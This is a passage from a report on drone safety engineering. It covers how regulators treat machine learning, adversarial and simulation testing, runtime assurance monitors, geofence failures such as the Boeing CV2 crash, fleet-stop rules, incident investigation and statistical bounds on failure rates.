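Both agencies have also worked on machine learning in aviation generally. In its 2024 concept paper, which is non-binding guidance, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, and check how the model behaves in adverse ones. It also asks them to address security threats specific to machine learning, such as poisoned training data and misleading inputs.

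The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety sets out principles and plans more than requirements. It distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use. A model that keeps learning can change after its last test, as happened in the simulation where a drone learned a backdoor near its landing pad.

An authorisation under SORA does not show that anyone tested the drone against such attacks. EASA excludes security from SORA's scope, although national authorities may consider cybersecurity separately. None of the 17 objectives mentions machine learning in its title, but the detailed criteria or an individual authority may demand more. Following the cybersecurity policies in the Part 108 proposal would not show that the drone was tested either, because an operator can protect its computers and passwords thoroughly without testing how the drone's cameras respond to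 a patterned umbrella.

A related weakness of the ground-risk formula is that it treats crashes as random. If a drone spends one hour in 1,000 over crowds, a random fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening there, but an attacker can wait for that hour. With the earlier figures, a random crash over the suburb causes 0.01 deaths on average and a deliberate one over the crowd causes 5, so a single attack could be as harmful as 500 random crashes over the suburb. An average over flight hours is a poor measure of this risk, which depends on whether anyone wants to attack and how easily they could succeed.

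Regulators could still require a test with a clear limit. Ghazanfari and colleagues list defences for aircraft cameras that include training on corrupted images, comparing the camera's view with lidar, and certified vision models. A certified model comes with a proof that no patch below a given size can change its output for a particular image. Regulators could set that size as the limit, much as they set a maximum wind speed. But such proofs generally cover only small patches, and the umbrella that drew drones closer was large enough to hide most of the person behind it.

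## What operators can do before, during and after a failure

Regulators approve a drone and the area it may fly in, but the operator decides each day which drones fly, with which software and over which streets. Those decisions can prevent some failures and limit the harm from others.

### Limits, simulated faults and staged releases

An operator should write down the conditions in which it has tested each model and refuse flights outside them. The limits have to be ones that dispatch software can measure and enforce, such as a minimum brightness, a minimum visibility and a list of surveyed streets. The limits for a landing model should include height, since a model trained only at 80 metres can fail at 20.

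Obstacle reports need to be precise. A report of a crane should give its position, height and reach, and the time when the report expires. If the boom is 50 metres long and the reported position may be off by 10 metres, drones have to stay at least 60 metres from that position, because the boom can swing. When the report expires, the software should treat the area as unknown, not clear.

Operators should use simulation to test safeguards as well as normal flight. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to suggest possible logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, then tested for them in simulators and confirmed 105 previously unknown flaws.

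One flaw in PX4 appears when an operator changes the drone's stored home height mid-flight. Suppose home is stored as 100 metres above sea level and the next waypoint is 50 metres above home, so the drone flies to 150 metres. If the operator then corrects the home height to 110 metres, the drone still flies to 150, but the arrival check now uses 160. The drone never registers its arrival and can circle the waypoint indefinitely. No sensor has failed, so a test that injects only sensor faults would miss this flaw. Another flaw occasionally makes PX4 ignore a command to pause. Simulations should therefore combine an injected fault with the command that staff would send in response.

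Operators should install new software on the fleet in stages. Suppose an update causes a crash once in 1,000 flights. A fleet making 6,000 flights a day would have about six crashes on the first day. If only 1% of the drones get the update, they make 60 flights a day, and the chance of a crash on the first day is about 6%. But the operator would need about 50 days to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, so a first week without a crash is only weak evidence that the update is safe.

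Operators can gather evidence faster with shadow mode, in which the new software runs on every drone and logs what it would have done while the old software stays in control. The fleet then completes the same 3,000 flights in half a day. In shadow mode, the faulty update at Pendleton might have logged a touchdown at 200 feet while the old software kept the motors running. Shadow mode can't show how a drone responds to the new software's commands, so a small group of drones still has to fly under the new software's control before the rest do.

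### A simple controller that takes over

Runtime assurance allows an unproven program to fly a drone as long as a simpler, better-tested one can take over. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, defines the parts of such a system. The unproven program, which the standard calls the complex function, may be a learned model or a commercial autopilot. The other parts work in five steps:

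1. An input manager discards impossible values and checks whether the remaining data are consistent.
2. A safety monitor calculates how close the drone is to a limit, such as a geofence (a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross).
3. If the drone passes a trigger threshold, which lies inside the limit, the monitor selects a recovery function, such as braking to a hover.
4. A switch sends the recovery function's commands to the drone and blocks those of the complex function.
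5. Once the complex function behaves acceptably again, the monitor can return control to it.

The threshold must leave room for the recovery. A drone flying towards a geofence at 15 metres a second, with the half-second delay and the braking assumed earlier, needs 30 metres to stop. If its position may be wrong by 5 metres, the threshold must be at least 35 metres inside the fence. If a tailwind also reduces the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the threshold must be at least 50 metres inside. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

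A threshold too far inside the fence causes needless takeovers. Control can also switch back and forth while the drone hovers near the threshold. The designer can prevent this switching by having the system take control 35 metres from the fence and return it only at 45 metres.

The standard allows a system to operate only in conditions where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid flight in those conditions, according to *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that revised the standard. A drone over a packed square may have an excellent monitor but no safe place to land. The rule forbids it to fly there, even if it rarely fails, unless it can always reach a safe landing place elsewhere.

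Operators need strong evidence that the monitor and the recovery function work. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors on NASA drones that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team proved that the monitors' code matched its specification and used randomized tests to look for crashes and excessive memory use. Such a proof does not show that the specification covers every hazard or that the sensor data are accurate. If a monitor receives a spoofed position, it can follow its specification and still calculate that the drone is inside the fence when it is outside. Similarly, a monitor for an image model can make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

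### NASA's flight test

*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of runtime assurance on a drone with eight motors. The system only logged the responses it would have chosen in 61 flights, and sent its responses to the autopilot in another 54.

| Hazard | Trigger | Response | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
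| Poor satellite positioning | Failure levels of 6 satellites and 10 m uncertainty | Land immediately | 1 |
| Low battery | Less than 200 s of flight left | Land immediately | 1 |
| Lost link to the pilot | Control signal below its limit | Fly to an assigned landing place | 2 |
| Obstacle | Less than 50 ft away | Hover | 3 |

The system combined the likelihood of a loss of control with the harm a crash would cause to people below, then chose no action, an assigned landing or an immediate landing. Another program checked that the autopilot could carry out the chosen response. It always allowed an immediate landing, but allowed a hover or an assigned landing only if the position and speed data were healthy.

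The system triggered the intended responses in the two flights that Ancel and colleagues describe in detail, but one flight shows the danger of fixed priorities. The drone was flying over a dense virtual crowd, in a narrow gap between two virtual buildings. The obstacle monitor recommended hovering, while the crowd calculation recommended landing immediately. Landing had priority, so the drone began to descend, and the pilot retook control within seconds.

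An immediate landing makes sense if a drone is about to fall anyway. This drone was working properly, and the system rated a loss of control as likely only because of a preset wind value. With a real crowd, the safeguard, which was meant to protect people, could have landed the drone among them unnecessarily.

The test shows that the system could choose and start a response, but not that the drone could complete it safely, because the pilot took over after each one. The same commercial autopilot also carried out the responses, and Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that the system had no independent controller to use if that autopilot failed.

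A newer design blends the two controllers instead of switching between them. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it on a modified F-16 fighter jet. In simple form, the blend is:

`command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × safe command`

Far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control, but λ rises towards 1 as the jet nears a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the jet stayed within its limits, even when the pilot tried to exceed them. Blending avoids an abrupt change of control and suits limits that the aircraft approaches gradually. It is less useful when a sensor fails suddenly. In these tests, the system also supervised a human pilot above an air base rather than a learned model in a street.

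### Six responses and their dangers

An operator can arrange a drone's responses as a ladder, from the mildest to the most drastic:

| Response | Useful when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Images arrive late or visibility falls | The drone is flying on its wings and needs speed to stay up |
| Hold position | Something blocks the way briefly | The drone has no reliable position or little battery left |
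| Reroute | An obstacle or event closes the planned route | Nobody has surveyed the new route, or it crosses a crowd |
| Return | The control link fails | The position is false, or a headwind makes the trip too long |
| Land | The drone cannot safely fly much further | People, traffic or water lie below |
| Cut power | A runaway drone is heading for something worse than what lies below | People are below and no parachute can open in time |

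A drone should sometimes skip steps on this ladder. If it has lost its position, holding and returning are both unsafe, so it may have to go straight to landing. Waiting can also rule out a later step, because two minutes of hovering may use the battery the drone needs to get home.

Wind also affects when a drone must turn back. An MK30 7.5 miles from its base needs just under 7 minutes to return at 67 miles an hour in still air, but about 10 minutes against a wind of 10 metres a second. A return rule based only on distance would therefore send some drones back too late. The software should calculate the return time from the measured wind and keep enough energy for a contingency landing on arrival.

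### How a geofence brought down a cargo drone

On 21 June 2019, a Boeing CV2 cargo drone crashed during a test flight in Beeville, Texas, after its own safeguards cut the power. The drone had 12 propellers and a maximum weight of 1,200 pounds. Its pilot could not steer it and had only three commands: go to a planned landing zone, land now or cut the power. The NTSB describes the sequence in its report on the accident, case DCA19CA170:

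1. A crosswind pushed the drone off its course beside the runway.
2. The drone detected the deviation and turned towards the nearest planned landing zone, but kept drifting.
3. It reached an inner geofence, which triggered an immediate landing.
4. It drifted on to an outer geofence before it could land, and the software cut power to all the motors.

The drone fell inside the test area and injured nobody. The outer fence therefore worked as Boeing had designed it to, but it also made a drifting aircraft fall. The NTSB gave the stronger-than-expected crosswind as the probable cause. Boeing concluded that it had done too few crosswind tests, could not measure the wind well enough during flights, and had left too little space between the landing zone and the geofence.

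A simple calculation shows how much space a landing can need:

`distance between fences ≥ drift speed × time to land`

Suppose a drone starts its landing at 20 metres, descends at 1.4 metres a second and drifts at 5 metres a second. The landing takes about 14 seconds, so the fences must be at least 70 metres apart. If they were only 30 metres apart, the drone would reach the outer fence and lose power while still 11 or 12 metres up.

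Cutting a drone's power when it crosses a geofence makes most sense when the land inside is empty and people live outside. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone project that uses a geofence this way. In a city, people are usually on both sides. A drone that drifts 10 metres past the boundary may be no more dangerous than before, while a power cut makes a crash certain. An urban drone should therefore lose power only if continuing would be worse than falling where it is.

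The drone in NASA's tests had a more conservative geofence. Its software continually calculated where the aircraft would fall if it lost all power, and ordered a landing before that path crossed the boundary. If air resistance is ignored, an MK30 cruising at a height of 61 metres would travel just over 100 metres forward as it fell, so its software would have to order a landing at least that far from the boundary.

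### What one supervisor can do in time

A person supervising many drones can't prevent the fastest failures. The first row below is based on the simulated flight-controller tests by Parmar and colleagues, and the second is based on the braking assumed earlier for the MK30.

| Event | Time available | What a supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| A gyroscope fails | Less than 1 s | Nothing |
| A crane appears 150 m ahead at top speed | About 1.3 s before braking must start | Nothing |
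| The battery has 200 s left | About 3 min, less the descent | Help to choose a landing place |
| Police close a square further along the route | Several minutes | Reroute the drone |

If a supervisor takes ten seconds to notice an alert, understand it and respond, a drone at top speed travels 326 metres. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), a study of alerts for test pilots, likewise notes that an alert has to predict danger early enough for the pilot to abort the manoeuvre.

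*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes a test flight in which a monitor reported to the remote pilot's control station, and suggests adding automatic responses later. That order makes sense while engineers are still checking for false alarms. But drones in a city fleet have to handle the first two events in the table by themselves.

The number of alerts also limits how many drones one person can supervise:

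`share of time busy = drones × alerts per hour × hours per alert`

Suppose one person supervises 20 drones, each of which raises an alert every two hours of flight. If each alert takes a minute to handle, the supervisor is busy for a sixth of the time, which seems manageable when the alerts are spread out. A minute is realistic, since a weak radio signal in one NASA flight kept the pilot waiting about that long. But a rain shower or a jammer can set off all 20 alerts at once, and the last drone would then wait 19 minutes, longer than many deliveries take.

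ASTM's standard lets a human act as the recovery function but requires that function to be available when the monitor selects it. A supervisor who is busy with another drone does not meet this condition. Each drone therefore needs a safe automatic response that doesn't wait for the supervisor. The supervisor is more useful for spotting patterns across the fleet, closing routes and stopping departures.

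### One event, one stop

A fleet-stop rule specifies in advance which drones must be grounded after a single event of a given kind. Without such a rule, staff have to judge an unclear situation while more drones take off. If 6,000 daily flights depart evenly over 12 hours, about 83 more drones would take off during a ten-minute discussion.

A workable rule could be:

| Event | What stops |
|---|---|
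| A drone goes silent, hits something or reports an unmapped obstacle | Every flight on that route and on routes that pass the same place |
| Motors stop in the air, a drone registers a false landing, or control fails without an obvious outside cause | Every drone with that software version |
| A drone seriously injures someone, a safeguard fails to act, or someone tampers with the update system | The whole fleet |

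Operators should have flights on a route stop automatically after a failure, because the two crane strikes near Phoenix were only nine minutes apart. A software fault calls for stopping flights beyond that route, because every drone running the same software has the same fault. *GURU* (2026) notes that software faults are also the main common-cause concern in nuclear control systems. Operators should treat an unexplained failure as a software fault until the evidence shows otherwise.

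A rule this strict will sometimes stop flights unnecessarily. If drones lose their data link on 1 flight in 1,000, a fleet of this size will have six route stops a day. That is tolerable if a route reopens as soon as the drone reconnects or someone confirms that it has landed safely. If most stops are caused by radio faults, the operator should improve the radio link instead of weakening the rule.

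Drones already in the air need separate instructions, because if they all made contingency landings at once, the stop could cause more harm than the original fault. After a route stop, they should go home by another route. After a software stop, they should avoid using the suspect function. If that function is the final landing, they can return to base, where staff can clear the pads before the drones land.

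### Preserving evidence and finding the cause

The operator should save the raw sensor readings as well as the state estimate, because a filter may have adjusted its estimate to match a false reading. At Pendleton, comparing the raw lidar data with the estimated height could show whether the lidar or the estimate failed first. Investigators also need the motor commands, the monitor's decisions, the map, the settings and the exact model file in use that day. Staff should copy all this before they restart the drone or install anything, since either could overwrite the evidence.

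The drone has to send some of its data before it crashes. It can continuously send its position, motor commands and monitor decisions, which take up far less space than images. Two minutes of images, at ten a second and 1 megabyte each, fill 1.2 gigabytes and take 16 minutes to send at 10 megabits a second. The drone can keep these in storage that survives an impact.

Operators should record more events than the law requires them to report. The FAA's reporting threshold excludes many contingency landings and nearly all monitor takeovers. These events happen more often than crashes, so operators who record them can find a weakness sooner. Sharing the records with regulators and competitors also lets other operators check their fleets for the same weakness.

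A convincing explanation of an accident should let engineers reproduce it, and should also explain why other flights did not fail. If a lidar error appeared in light rain after a software update, engineers could replay wet and dry flights with both the old and the new software. The comparison would show whether the error requires the rain, the update or both.

Investigators don't always find the cause of a failure. For example, they did not find what caused the vibrations that led to the Swiss parachute accident. When the cause is unknown, the operator can resume flights only with restrictions that protect against every possible cause that hasn't been ruled out.

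The conditions for restarting should match the scope of the stop. A route can reopen once someone has located the obstacle and updated the map. If a software version was withdrawn, the corrected version should enter service only after it passes a test that the old version failed, and it should be introduced in stages. After a fleet-wide stop, the operator should reopen one site at a time. The person who approves the restart should not be responsible for delivery targets.

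### What flights without an event can prove

If an event has a probability p on each flight, the probability of n flights without one is:

`(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)`

To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05. Then np is about 3, so:

`p < 3/n`

If an operator completes 180,000 flights without an event, the upper bound on the true event rate is about 1 in 60,000. At 6,000 flights a day, those flights take 30 days. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million takes 3 million flights without an event, or 500 days. If one event occurs in the 180,000 flights, the bound rises to about 1 in 38,000.

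The flights also have to be comparable. The FAA's BEYOND programme, which tests drone operations with state and local governments, logged more than 48,000 BVLOS flights in its first phase, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations*. Even if a particular failure had never occurred in those flights, the upper bound on its rate would still be 1 in 16,000 flights. That bound would also apply to a mix of operators and conditions rather than to any one drone.

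Software updates make the problem harder, because a new version may have new faults. An operator that updates its whole fleet every month never collects more than about 180,000 flights on one version, so it can never show a failure rate below 1 in 60,000 from flight experience alone. Runtime assurance partly solves this. ASTM wrote its standard so that developers could upgrade the complex function without changing the monitor and recovery function, which lets evidence about those parts accumulate across updates. But the operator still has to count how often the recovery function takes over, because if a new version triggers it ten times as often, it has ten times as many chances to fail.

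Targeted tests can provide evidence much faster than ordinary flights:

`failure rate = how often the condition occurs × chance of failure when it does`

Suppose heavy dust affects 1 flight in 1,000. If a drone makes 300 test flights in heavy dust without a false height reading, the chance of a false reading on a flight in those conditions is below 1%. The rate of dust-related false readings over all flights is then below 1 in 100,000. Establishing the same bound through ordinary flying would take 300,000 flights. This method works only if the test dust resembles the dust over the city, and it doesn't cover conditions that nobody thought to test.
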